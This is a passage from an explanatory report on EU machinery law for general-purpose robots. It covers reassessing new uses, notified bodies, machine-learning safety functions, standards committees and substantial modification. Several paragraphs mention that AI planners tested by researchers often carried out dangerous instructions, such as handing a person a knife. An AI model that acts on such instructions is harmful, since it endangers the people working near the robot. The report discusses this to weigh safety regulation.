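The company might also want to open a collection counter or show school groups around. The manufacturer declared the robot for a warehouse closed to the public, so admitting visitors would widen its limits even if nobody changed a setting.

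Under Annex III, manufacturers can protect people from autonomous mobile machinery by confining it to an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or by equipping it to detect people, animals and obstacles. Some robots will need both. If the warehouse robot relies on the enclosure, letting people through the door removes the main protection. If it relies on detection, the company has to find out whether the sensors reliably detect a small child crouching behind a pallet. The instructions must describe the robot's intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones, so the company should at least be able to see what the manufacturer assumed.

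The company must reassess the risk, because it is changing who can come near the robot. It will probably need help, since it cannot rely on ISO's industrial robot standard in a public area. The manufacturer could assess and declare the new use, or an integrator could design a barrier that keeps visitors away from the robot. The company's duties towards visitors come mainly from national law, because the work equipment directive protects only workers. The American general duty clause is similarly limited to employees.

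The company can avoid most of this work by parking the robot behind a locked door during visits. That narrows the robot's use, and the company can do it on its own authority.

### Giving the warehouse robot a new task by voice

Suppose a worker tells the robot to take a 4 kg box to bench 6 instead of bench 4. The manufacturer has already assessed this kind of task, so the site operator only has to make sure that its own assessment covers the route. One assessment can cover a whole class of tasks, such as moving boxes of up to 5 kg between any of the benches, so the operator does not need a new one for every order. If bench 6 is at the top of a steep ramp that nobody considered, the operator must assess the ramp before the robot goes there.

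If the worker instead wants the robot to hand tools to Anna, the company must reassess the task with help from the manufacturer or an integrator before anyone gives the order. It should also ask whether Anna has to be there. If the robot could leave the tools on a bench and back away, the company would struggle to justify an exception to the rule that keeps workers on foot out of the robot's way.

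The inspection rules probably will not prompt this reassessment, because they refer to events such as installation, modification work and accidents, not spoken orders. The employer's general duties still apply, but the law does not specify when a competent person must examine the new task. The company has to decide this itself, for example by requiring a trained supervisor to approve each new kind of task before the robot first attempts it.

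The company operating the site also has to control who can give the robot orders. Letting it take orders from any voice is hard to reconcile with the company's duty to restrict risky equipment to authorised users. Annex III requires manufacturers to prevent unauthorised use of a mobile machine's controls where necessary. They could do this by having the robot accept tasks only through a headset assigned to a trained worker. The worker must follow the company's training and instructions, but the company remains responsible for assessing the task.

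## When an outside certifier must approve the robot

EU law requires an outside certifier only for the products listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. Most machines are checked only by their manufacturer, and the buyer of the warehouse robot cannot tell from its CE marking whether anyone else has checked it. Annex I does not list robots as such, but a robot can still need a certifier because of how its safety functions work.

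### The three routes in Article 25

Article 25 of the Regulation sets out three routes to the CE marking.

If Annex I does not list the machine, the manufacturer must assess it alone, because under the article the manufacturer "shall apply" the self-assessment procedure.

If Part B of Annex I lists the product, the manufacturer may assess it alone only by following harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant essential requirements. If the standards leave out one of those requirements, the manufacturer needs a notified body. Part B mostly lists dangerous conventional machines such as circular saws and metal presses, but it also includes devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions.

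If Part A lists the product, the manufacturer always needs a notified body, even if it follows every available standard. Part A has only six categories. Four cover conventional equipment, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered nail guns, and the other two concern machine learning.

A notified body's role depends on the procedure used. In a type-examination, it examines the design, and the manufacturer then makes sure on its own that each unit matches it. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. In unit verification, it examines an individual machine, which suits a one-off installation better than a robot sold by the thousand.

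The warehouse robot's scanner is probably a Part B product if another company sells it separately. That company then has to follow the Part B route, and the robot's manufacturer only has to build the scanner in properly.

### Machine learning that performs a safety function

Points 5 and 6 of Part A cover systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Point 5 applies to safety components sold separately. Point 6 applies to machines with such a system built in, if that system has not been sold separately.

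Point 6 applies "in respect only of those systems", so the notified body assesses the learning system and not the whole robot. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm this reading, and notified bodies must apply the group's documents as general guidance.

Suppose the warehouse robot had a camera system that learned to recognise people and set how close they could come. The notified body would examine that system. It would need to know the robot's braking distance, because the camera must detect a person early enough for the robot to stop, but it would not approve the brakes, the gripper or the 5 kg limit. The body's identification number would still follow the CE marking on the robot, and a buyer could easily assume the body had approved the whole robot.

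The table shows how the route changes with the design.

| Design of the warehouse robot | Who must assess it before the sale |
| --- | --- |
| An AI model plans tasks, while a conventional scanner and controller limit speed and distance | The manufacturer alone |
| A built-in camera system sets the protective distance and keeps learning after the sale | A notified body for the camera system, the manufacturer for the rest |
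| A supplier sells the same learning camera system separately, and the robot's manufacturer installs it | A notified body for the supplier's product, the manufacturer alone for the robot |
| A built-in camera system sets the protective distance, but its model stops learning before the sale | Disputed |

### Why an AI planner can avoid outside assessment

The first design in the table is the usual two-layer arrangement, with AI models above a conventional safety controller. Neither layer comes under point 5 or 6. A safety function is one that reduces a risk, and the planning model's function is to get boxes moved, even though its decisions may affect people's safety more than anything else in the machine. The speed monitor does reduce a risk, but it does not use machine learning.

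The AI counts as a safety function if the manufacturer relies on it in its risk assessment, even if the manufacturer calls it a convenience feature. For example, the model's refusal to hand Anna a knife is a safety function if the manufacturer counts on it. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to deal with the knife in some other way, such as keeping the robot away from people whenever its gripper is closed. But nobody outside the company has to read the risk assessment before the sale, so if the manufacturer quietly relies on the model's refusals, the authorities may find out only after an accident.

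The EU's AI Act has a broader concept of safety. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is also a "safety component" if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. One example is a system that times lift doors for efficiency but could injure someone if it malfunctioned. A planner that might have a robot hand someone a knife seems to fit that description.

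This broader definition probably makes no difference for the planner. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment, which the European Commission determines from Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. If the robot is not in Annex I, its planner is not high-risk, and the high-risk AI requirements that the Commission must add to Annex III by August 2028 will not apply to it. The July 2026 amendment, which moved those requirements into machinery law, left Article 25 and Annex I unchanged.

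### Should the planner need a certifier?

One argument for the present rule is that it encourages the safer design. Engineers know how to test a speed monitor and grade its reliability, so a manufacturer that leaves speed and distance to conventional electronics has less need for an outside check. It is also unclear how a notified body would certify a planner. EUROGIP notes that harmonised standards addressing AI are not yet available under the Machinery Regulation. A good score on a general benchmark would not be enough. Manufacturers also update these models often, and if each update needed a new examination, robots might have to run an older, less safe model for months.

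The argument against the rule is that conventional electronics cannot recognise a knife or a medicine bottle. The AI models that Chang and colleagues tested often caused harm when given dangerous instructions. It is hard to explain why the guard on a tractor's drive shaft always needs an outside certifier when such a model does not.

The rule can also discourage useful protection. A manufacturer that adds a learning system to recognise blades and block handovers may have to pay for an outside assessment, while a competitor that leaves decisions about blades to the planner avoids the cost. Some advocates of strict rules also focus on AI with a protective role. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* calls robust requirements a necessity where AI "is responsible for protecting workers". That argument does not obviously cover a planner that endangers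 workers but is not responsible for protecting them.

At least until someone develops a convincing test for the planner, a notified body would probably do better to check the manufacturer's argument that safety doesn't depend on it than to certify the planner itself. The manufacturer would list the dangerous requests it can foresee and show what would prevent an injury if the planner agreed to each one. Certifiers could check much of this with their existing methods. Self-assessment may be enough for a robot that does a short list of jobs in a closed warehouse, but it is much harder to defend for one that works among the public.

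The Commission can add categories to Annex I without new legislation, but it needs evidence of serious risk. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), the Commission considers harm from intended use and foreseeable misuse, defects found by the authorities, and accidents and serious "close calls", including accident data for at least the preceding four years. General-purpose robots have hardly been in use long enough to produce such a record.

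Another gap in the European Commission's current study of machinery accidents is that it concentrates on accidents at work. According to the Commission's draft minutes from April 2026, this is because the structure of the European Injury Database, which also covers other accidents, was incompatible with the rest of the data. If a household robot left medicine within a toddler's reach, a resulting poisoning would probably not appear in the study's figures.

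### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a system that keeps learning after the sale, but it is less clear whether the term covers a model whose parameters stay fixed once the manufacturer has trained it. Most AI models in machines are fixed in this way, so the number of manufacturers that need a notified body depends on the answer.

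Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a broad reading that includes frozen models. It argues that the risk comes from learned behaviour, which is hard to predict even after the system stops learning. On this view, a camera system with a frozen neural network needs outside assessment if it protects people. Intertek would benefit commercially from this reading.

The wording better supports a narrow reading. In ordinary language, something that evolves is still changing. Annex III also requires manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise over the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. A frozen model has no intended evolution after the sale. IBF Solutions treats this passage as the Regulation's definition of AI, which would make "self-evolving" roughly equivalent to "AI" and so support Intertek's reading. But the passage is about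 future changes, so it would be an odd definition of a technology that mostly stays fixed after the sale.

The better argument for the broad reading is that points 5 and 6 would cover very little under the narrow one. Few manufacturers would let a safety function keep learning in a customer's building, particularly since Annex III prohibits changes that could create a hazard. Lawmakers do not usually write a new category for products that hardly exist, but they may have done so here because a protective system that rewrites itself would be unusually dangerous.

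Lawyers have not settled the question. The international law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) calls the new categories "AI-related machinery", a label that fits either reading.

The Commission also has not settled whether the Machinery Regulation's term "self-evolving" covers frozen models. Its draft guidelines on high-risk AI list, as an example of a safety component, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops the robot. Many such systems have frozen models. But the guidelines interpret the AI Act's definition of a safety component and do not explain what "self-evolving" means.

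The Commission's guide to the Regulation may eventually provide an answer. In November 2025, the subgroup working on AI safety functions planned to have three teams each draft a text by 12 January 2026 (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). IBF Solutions reports that the editorial group had still not fully approved the draft in October 2026. Manufacturers may therefore have to decide for themselves how to interpret the Regulation before it starts to apply in January 2027.

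The choice between the broad and narrow readings matters less for a camera system that a company sells separately. Even if "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, a device that detects people is still in Part B, and its maker needs a notified body unless specific standards cover all the relevant requirements. Part B has no equivalent of point 6 for systems built into a machine. A robot manufacturer that develops its own frozen camera system could therefore need outside assessment under the broad reading but not under the narrow one.

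A cautious manufacturer would probably ask a notified body to assess the system anyway. If the manufacturer relied on the narrow reading and a court later rejected that reading, its robots would have reached the market through the wrong procedure. The authorities could require the manufacturer to correct this, and could have the robots withdrawn if it did not.

### What a notified body can and cannot do

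A notified body's main power is to refuse a certificate. If a product does not meet the essential requirements, the body must require corrections and may not issue a certificate until the manufacturer has made them. If it has approved a manufacturer's quality system and later finds that the machines no longer comply, it must require corrections, and suspend or withdraw the approval if necessary. A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years from the date of issue, so if a manufacturer obtains one before January 2027, part of that time passes before the certificate can be used.

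The manufacturer declares the robot's intended use, and a notified body decides only whether the system meets the requirements for that use. The body can still influence that declaration. If it refuses to certify a camera system for places with small children, the manufacturer may declare the robot for use only around adults. But the body may not work out that change for the manufacturer, because the European Union forbids notified bodies to do consultancy work that could compromise their independence.

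A notified body might not look at how the manufacturer advertises the robot. In a document about emission figures, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery concluded that a body need not check sales literature during a type-examination, because it is not part of the technical file. By the same reasoning, a body could certify a robot for use at a distance from people without watching a promotional film that shows it handing someone a screwdriver. After the sale, the authorities, not the notified body, decide whether to order a recall.

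The written rules on independence are strict. Neither the body nor its assessors may be the designer, manufacturer, supplier, buyer or user of the products they assess. The pay of managers and assessors may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. The body must also carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability.

The manufacturer chooses the certifier and pays its fees, so a certifier that often refuses certificates may lose customers. The European Union partly addresses this by requiring certifiers to report refusals to their national authority and to share relevant information about negative results with others that assess the same kind of product. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to take a rejected system to a more lenient certifier. The Commission can also investigate a certifier whose competence is in doubt and have its authorisation withdrawn.

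### Are there enough notified bodies?

Certifiers have been able to apply for authorisation under the new rules since January 2024. TÜV SÜD was the first to receive it, and TÜV Rheinland had joined it by April 2025, according to Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as ‘Notified Body’* (2025). Each authorisation covers particular categories of product, so the total number of bodies doesn't show how many can assess a given robot. For example, a body with expertise in circular saws may have no authority to assess a learning camera system. The Commission's public list shows what each body may assess.

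It is uncertain whether enough notified bodies are ready to assess AI. In May 2026, their working groups were still organised mainly around conventional products such as woodworking machines, presses and refuse trucks. The bodies had a group for safety components, and an ad hoc group had worked on points 5 and 6, but they had no permanent group for robots or AI. Without harmonised standards for AI, assessors have to judge each system against the general wording of Annex III, which takes longer and makes disagreement between bodies more likely.

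Demand is equally hard to predict. If "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning, a few specialised bodies may be enough. If Intertek is right, many robots with an AI system that protects people will need an assessment, and a queue seems likely. The new cybersecurity requirements may also take up assessors' time, because Part B products need a notified body where standards do not fully cover those requirements. The European Commission has reduced the work by letting manufacturers with a valid certificate under the old Directive obtain a supplementary one that covers only the new AI or cybersecurity requirements, according to its draft minutes.

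### Voluntary certificates

A manufacturer can also pay a certifier to test a robot that does not legally need outside assessment. The certifier may also be a notified body for other products, and its logo may look just as official. But the law requires a notified body to keep its official tasks separate from its other activities, and a voluntary test does not entitle the manufacturer to put the body's number after the CE marking. If Annex I does not cover the robot, any certificate from a private testing company is voluntary under machinery law.

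Such a certificate can still be useful if the buyer checks what it covers. For example, a certifier might confirm that the emergency stop and speed monitoring of one humanoid model, running one version of its safety software, reach performance level d under ISO 13849-1. This would be good evidence that those two functions are reliable, but not that the robot keeps its balance with a 15 kg box or refuses to fetch a knife. The certificate also might not apply after the next software update. An advertisement that called the robot "safety certified" would be misleading because only those two functions were certified.

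## Who writes the rules that the limits must meet

Manufacturers and notified bodies check robots against rules that others wrote. The EU's lawmakers wrote the general requirements, but committees of engineers set most of the numerical limits. To work out how fast the warehouse robot could touch a worker's chest, the integrator used a 280 N force limit from an ISO specification, which no parliament had voted on.

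### How a committee's text gains legal effect

The industrial safety working group of ISO/TC 299, ISO's committee on robotics, drafts ISO 10218. The national standards bodies on the committee comment and vote on the drafts. According to ISO, 33 of these bodies participate and another 10 observe.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) then adopts the ISO text as a European standard and adds "EN" to its name. The European version has an annex showing which legal requirements each part of the standard covers.

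The European Commission decides whether to list the resulting standard. Its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 under the old Machinery Directive. The Commission had asked for standards to support that Directive in December 2006, and it treated the new edition as an answer to that request. It assessed the text with CEN, found that the text met the safety objectives it was meant to cover, and published the reference on 7 September 2026, the day the presumption of conformity began.

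ISO had published the standard in February 2025, about a year and a half earlier. In the meantime, following the new edition gave a manufacturer no presumption of conformity. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an unresolved copyright problem at one point made it doubtful that the Commission would list the edition at all. ISO sells its standards, but the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards.

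In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court also held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the European Commission must monitor their development in detail. The Commission accepts that duty, but says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard satisfies the law. It can therefore refuse to list a standard whose force limit it considers unsafe, but it cannot write a better limit into the standard. The European Parliament or a member state can object after the listing, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

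### What the listing is worth after 20 January 2027

The September listing will last about four and a half months, because the same decision repeals the whole list of standards under the Directive from 20 January 2027, when the Directive ends. A robot cell that enters the market on or after that date can benefit from the presumption only if the Commission has listed the standard again under the Machinery Regulation.

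The Commission had not published a list of standards under the Machinery Regulation by 21 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*. It was preparing the first one and expected to publish it before the end of the year. The list should include the vast majority of the more than 800 standards now listed under the Directive.

To prepare the list, technical committees at CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, Cenelec, have been comparing each standard only with the requirements that the Regulation adds or significantly changes. If a standard doesn't cover one of these requirements, the Commission can list the standard with a restriction that excludes that requirement from the presumption. In October 2026, Commission officials gave the example of a standard for two-roll mills, which process rubber and plastics. The possible restrictions concerned protection against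 corruption of software and data, the safety of control systems, and moving parts.

ISO 10218 could well receive similar restrictions. The Regulation's section on control systems contains the new rules for self-evolving machines, and a standard drafted mainly for conventional industrial robots may not cover them. The new edition includes material on cybersecurity, so it may cover protection against corruption more fully. With such restrictions, a manufacturer could rely on the standard for guards and speed monitoring, but would have to show by other means that a learning robot stays within its defined task.

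If the list is late, manufacturers can still follow ISO 10218. Doing so would remain good evidence of sound engineering, but the authorities would no longer have to presume that a robot built to the standard meets the law. The delay would matter more to a company that sells scanners for detecting people, because without a listed standard the company would need a notified body to assess the scanners.

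Relisting old standards also doesn't cover subjects that have no standard yet. In January 2025, the Commission asked CEN and Cenelec for new standards on self-evolving machinery, autonomous mobile machinery, protection against corruption and the risks of emerging technologies. These are probably the standards that matter most for a general-purpose robot. The Commission wanted the most urgent ones by 20 January 2026, but the two organisations could not meet that date for all of them. They had warned in 2021 that they would have too little time to adapt standards to the new law.

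The Commission proposed a new law on standardisation in October 2026. It expects the changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may write "common specifications" itself as a fallback, and create repositories where anyone could read harmonised standards for free. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it. Even a four-year process would be slow for robots whose AI models change every few months.

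### Who sits on the committees

National standards bodies send experts to ISO's working groups, and many of these experts work for companies with a commercial interest in the result. For example, Nelson Shea (2020) presented the industrial safety group's plans in *ISO TC299 WG3 Industrial robotics, Safety* as Global Technical Compliance Officer at Universal Robots. Others have mixed backgrounds. Matthias Umbreit, who wrote IBF's article on the new robot standards, takes part in the robotics committee and runs an engineering office whose clients include machine makers, machine users and public authorities. Umbreit previously advised CEN on machine safety on the Commission's behalf.

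National committees can have an industrial purpose too. Ireland's committee on robot standards began as a working group that followed ISO's work for a national steering committee. According to NSAI, the steering committee aimed to help Irish manufacturers introduce robots that work alongside people.

Four outside organisations have a formal liaison with ISO's robotics committee: the industry and research association euRobotics, the International Federation of Robotics, the engineering institute IEEE and the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. None is a trade union or a consumer group. Unions and consumers can still take part through a national standards body, but they need someone with the expertise and time, and usually an employer willing to pay for both.

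Critics argue that companies dominate such committees and so write the rules for their own products. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, makes this argument in *Bias baked in* (2025) about JTC 21, the joint CEN and Cenelec committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act. The campaigners describe Europe's standards bodies for AI as "heavily skewed towards the tech industry" and object that these bodies meet in private. They did not study the robot committees, but the membership of those committees gives some reason for the same concern.

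One reply is that anyone may join. The euRobotics *ISO standardisation newsletter* (2017) described the robot working groups as open to industry, academia and general society, including professional end users. The European Commission adds that it supervises the process. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) also pointed out that transparency is part of the code of conduct that every participant must respect.

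Outsiders cannot easily check these assurances. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the responsible Commission department replied in August 2025 that it had no documents showing them, although its officials attend the meetings. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has noted that the Court's ruling on access to finished standards did not settle whether the public may also see meeting minutes and participant lists. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

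It also makes practical sense to include robot manufacturers on standards committees, since they know their machines best. The industry doesn't seem to have got everything it wanted in the contact limits, since most of them are set at the onset of pain rather than injury. Companies may have more influence over which standards a committee starts and how soon it finishes them than over the limits themselves. For example, a manufacturer gains little from a numerical limit on how hard its robot may bump into a child, and no organization with a formal liaison to the robotics committee has the job of asking for one.

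### The gaps around ISO 10218

ISO 10218 does not cover consumer products, places open to the public, or the hazards that arise when a robot moves from place to place. ISO is filling these gaps with separate standards, most of which were unfinished when it last updated their status in June 2026.

| Robot and place | ISO standard | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial robot arm in a closed workplace | ISO 10218 | Published in 2025, listed under the Directive in September 2026 |
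| Mobile robot in a closed workplace, stable without power | New standard for industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| Mobile robot in a closed workplace, needs power to balance | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Service robot in a shop, office or home | Revision of ISO 13482 | Final draft awaiting approval |

The warehouse robot needs the first two standards, one for its arms and one for its driving. ISO excludes industrial trucks from the draft for mobile robots because they already have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. A wheeled base that carries boxes around a warehouse does much the same job as a driverless truck, so its manufacturer may have to decide which standard describes it better. If the warehouse later opens a collection counter, the standard for service robots might fit the same robot better.

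The United States is further ahead on standards for driving. According to ANSI, its national standard for industrial mobile robots has had a part on the robot itself since 2020, in addition to the 2026 part for users. Following the US standard does not create a presumption of conformity in the EU.

### Robots that have to balance

ISO is developing ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need continuous control to stay upright. Its scope includes two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance, with any number of arms. Humanoids like those in car plants would normally be covered.

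The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Within them, it leaves out several kinds of robot and hazard:

- robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under a person's control, for example by remote control
- robots that people ride or wear
- commercial and industrial floor-cleaning robots
- hazards from severe conditions, such as work in freezers
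- hazards from special hygiene requirements
- hazards from dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acids

Some of these exclusions are hard to apply to a robot that can change jobs. A humanoid might walk by itself in the morning and be steered by a remote operator in the afternoon. The word "solely" suggests the draft would still cover it, because the operator controls its travel only part of the time, but a manufacturer would want that confirmed. A humanoid that stacks boxes could also be told to fetch a drum of acid. The draft would cover the robot but not the hazards of handling that load, so the manufacturer would have to assess those hazards without guidance from the draft.

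ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into applications, as with ISO 10218, so the question of who assesses a task that a worker assigns by voice will arise again.

CEN began a project to adopt the first part in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. But a committee draft is an early stage. The national bodies still have to vote on later drafts, then CEN must adopt the text and the Commission must assess it. Manufacturers will therefore almost certainly sell humanoids under the Machinery Regulation for some time before any listed standard covers their balance. Until then, each manufacturer has to decide how a humanoid should stop without falling on someone, and show that its solution meets Annex III.

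### Robots in shops and homes

Outside industrial workplaces, the main standard is ISO 13482. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that help people move around. The revision described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* broadens this to service robots in personal and commercial use, potentially including both household helpers and hotel serving robots. It covers the conditions for physical contact with people and excludes industrial and medical robots.

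Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, has criticized the revision. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports Lee's objection that the proposed text covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different use scenarios, but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no enforcement mechanism.

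The complaint about enforcement is the weakest of the three, because a standards body has no power to inspect or fine anyone. Governments enforce standards by building them into their laws, as the EU does through the presumption of conformity. *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*, from Loughborough University, likewise recommends standards tailored to homes, based on models such as ISO 13482, with national governments enforcing them through legislation and certification.

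The lack of contact limits for home robots is harder to excuse. An integrator in a factory can look up how hard an arm may press on a worker's chest. If the standard for homes gives no such figure, the manufacturer must choose one for an elderly person or a toddler, and two competent manufacturers may choose very different figures. Without a common test method, buyers cannot compare the results. Manufacturers therefore have the most discretion over contact with the people least able to protect themselves.

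The committee could reply that it has no sound figures to publish. The existing contact limits come largely from tests that press a probe against healthy adult volunteers until it hurts, and these tests can't be repeated on small children. A limit based on guesswork could give manufacturers false confidence. An ISO working group on biomechanical data and ways of validating contact between people and robots may eventually supply better figures. Until then, the committee could still do more. For example, it could specify how to measure contact forces and require manufacturers to publish the results, leaving the limits for a later edition.

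A force limit would not help with dangers such as misplaced medicine. A standard for those would need to test which instructions the robot will carry out, and the work on AI standards is happening mostly in other committees and under another law.

### Moving the AI rules into machinery law

The EU originally meant the AI Act to regulate high-risk AI in machines directly. Annex I of the Act lists other EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, but for products covered by Section B laws, lawmakers have to write the requirements into the product law itself. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B.

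The Commission must now add the requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it can adopt itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies, lists what they must reflect, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and quality management. Manufacturers would also have to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. If a manufacturer had to collect reports of what owners ask their robots to do, it would struggle to claim later that a common misuse was unforeseeable.

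These requirements will cover only high-risk AI, so they will not normally apply to the AI planner in the warehouse robot. For products in Part B of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, the requirements can apply even if the manufacturer avoids outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The UK government, whose memorandum the Department reproduces, expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

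In the meantime, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to machines. From 20 January 2027, manufacturers must meet the existing Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour. If they follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, their machines are presumed to meet the machinery requirements that those standards cover. EUROGIP says this option lasts until the Commission lists AI standards, or adopts common specifications, under the Machinery Regulation.

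That option depends on JTC 21, which was still drafting the AI Act standards when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. The complaint about company influence in that committee matters for robots too, because the committee's standards could become the first detailed rules on AI in robots with legal effect in the EU, even though they are meant for AI in general.

### Double assessment and worker safety

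Industry supported the move because it did not want to comply with two laws for one machine. For example, it feared that a camera system that uses AI to detect people near a robot would need two assessments, one under the AI Act and another as part of the complete machine. In meetings that the UK government held in Belfast, the main concern businesses raised was the complexity of complying with both laws.

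The phrase "double assessment" overstates the problem, because the AI Act already required manufacturers of Section A products to check the AI requirements within the product's ordinary conformity assessment. Industry's better argument is that two laws mean two definitions of "safety-related" and two sets of standards, which can conflict. A small robot maker would need to pay lawyers to work out which prevails, and that money might be better spent on testing the robot.

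Trade unions look at how the change affects worker safety, as the Social Europe article on simpler AI rules did. One reason for concern is that between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers can sell machines with safety-related AI without meeting the AI Act's detailed requirements on matters such as training data and human oversight. Robots stay in service for years, so many sold in that period will probably still be working beside people in the 2030s.

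Workers' representatives also have reason to worry about what the Commission will write. It must ensure that the delegated act reflects the relevant AI Act requirements, but "reflect" leaves room for interpretation. The UK government expects in its memorandum that the Commission will be able to consider the particular features of the machinery sector, which "would allow for further streamlining". A union could reasonably read that as permission to weaken the requirements. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the machinery amendment, so the analysis it published to support the proposal probably did not examine how the amendment would affect workers.

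The outcome depends mostly on the delegated act. If it fully preserves the incident reporting and human oversight duties, workers will have lost some time but little protection, and manufacturers will have one law to follow instead of two. The unions will have been right if the act weakens those duties to suit the industry.

### China's framework for humanoid robots

China is planning its standards for humanoids more centrally. In 2026, a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a national framework for humanoid robots and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls a physical body. Its six parts cover common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. Committees still have to write most of the planned standards, so the framework does not itself set how fast a robot's arm may move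 near a person.

China puts standards for components, complete robots and safety into one plan. In Europe, a humanoid's maker has to combine standards on arms, balance and AI from separate committees that work to different timetables. A single plan should make it easier to spot a missing standard, such as one for robots that move between a warehouse and a shop. But the ministry is also responsible for developing China's humanoid industry, which would probably concern anyone who worries about manufacturers sitting on Europe's standards committees.

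Chinese standards also get their legal force differently from EU ones. China's Standardization Law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones, which are generally voluntary. If China made a force limit for humanoids mandatory, a manufacturer could not sell a robot there that exceeded it, however good its safety evidence was. In the EU, the manufacturer could rely on that evidence instead of a harmonised standard.

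## When a new use makes someone else the manufacturer

A robot has to meet the EU's safety requirements when it enters the market or first goes into use. Afterwards, its buyer can fit a different gripper, install new software or give it a different job. Under the Machinery Regulation, some buyers become the robot's legal manufacturer, but only if they modify it. A general-purpose robot can start a much more dangerous job without any obvious modification.

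### Why the EU wrote a rule on modifications

The old Machinery Directive has no such rule. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) says that people commonly modify machines already on the market, for example to add a function or improve performance. If someone does this without the manufacturer's agreement, the machine may no longer meet the essential requirements. Some national authorities that check products on the market also wanted a new assessment and a new CE marking for any software update that affected safety and that the manufacturer's first risk assessment had not covered.

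Under the Directive, national bodies, manufacturers, integrators and outside experts had to judge for themselves which changes called for a new CE marking, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Germany's labour ministry issued a paper to help them, presented on the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) page *Interpretation Paper "Substantial Modification to Machinery"* (2015). The page lists more powerful drives, protective devices and new control software as changes that might make a machine legally new. These are all changes to the machine itself, and that focus made sense when a machine rarely got a new job without being modified.

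### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(16) of the Regulation, a modification is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone modifies the machine by physical or digital means after it has entered the market or gone into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the modification.
- The modification affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
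- The machine then requires either guards or protective devices that make it necessary to change the safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Because of the condition about protective measures, many dangerous changes do not count as substantial modifications. Adding a plain fence leaves the safety control system unchanged, because the fence sends no signal to the robot. A modification that requires a new scanner can be substantial, because the safety controller has to process the scanner's signal. Padding a gripper, lowering a speed setting and training the staff do not meet the condition, even when they are necessary. In the preamble, the European Union refers more loosely to "new significant protective measures", but the article's narrower wording prevails.

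If the modified robot requires a scanner, a company that runs it without one is still the manufacturer, and the robot is unsafe.

The meaning of "foresee" is less clear, but the more sensible reading is that a manufacturer foresees a modification if it has assessed it and allowed for it. Merely predicting the modification shouldn't be enough. A careful manufacturer predicts that some buyers will override the load limit, because it has to assess predictable misuse, and those buyers would then escape responsibility because the manufacturer had predicted what they would do. The European Union's definition of a machine's lifetime also supports the narrower reading, since it lists modifications "foreseen by the manufacturer" alongside ordinary stages such as transport, assembly and dismantling.

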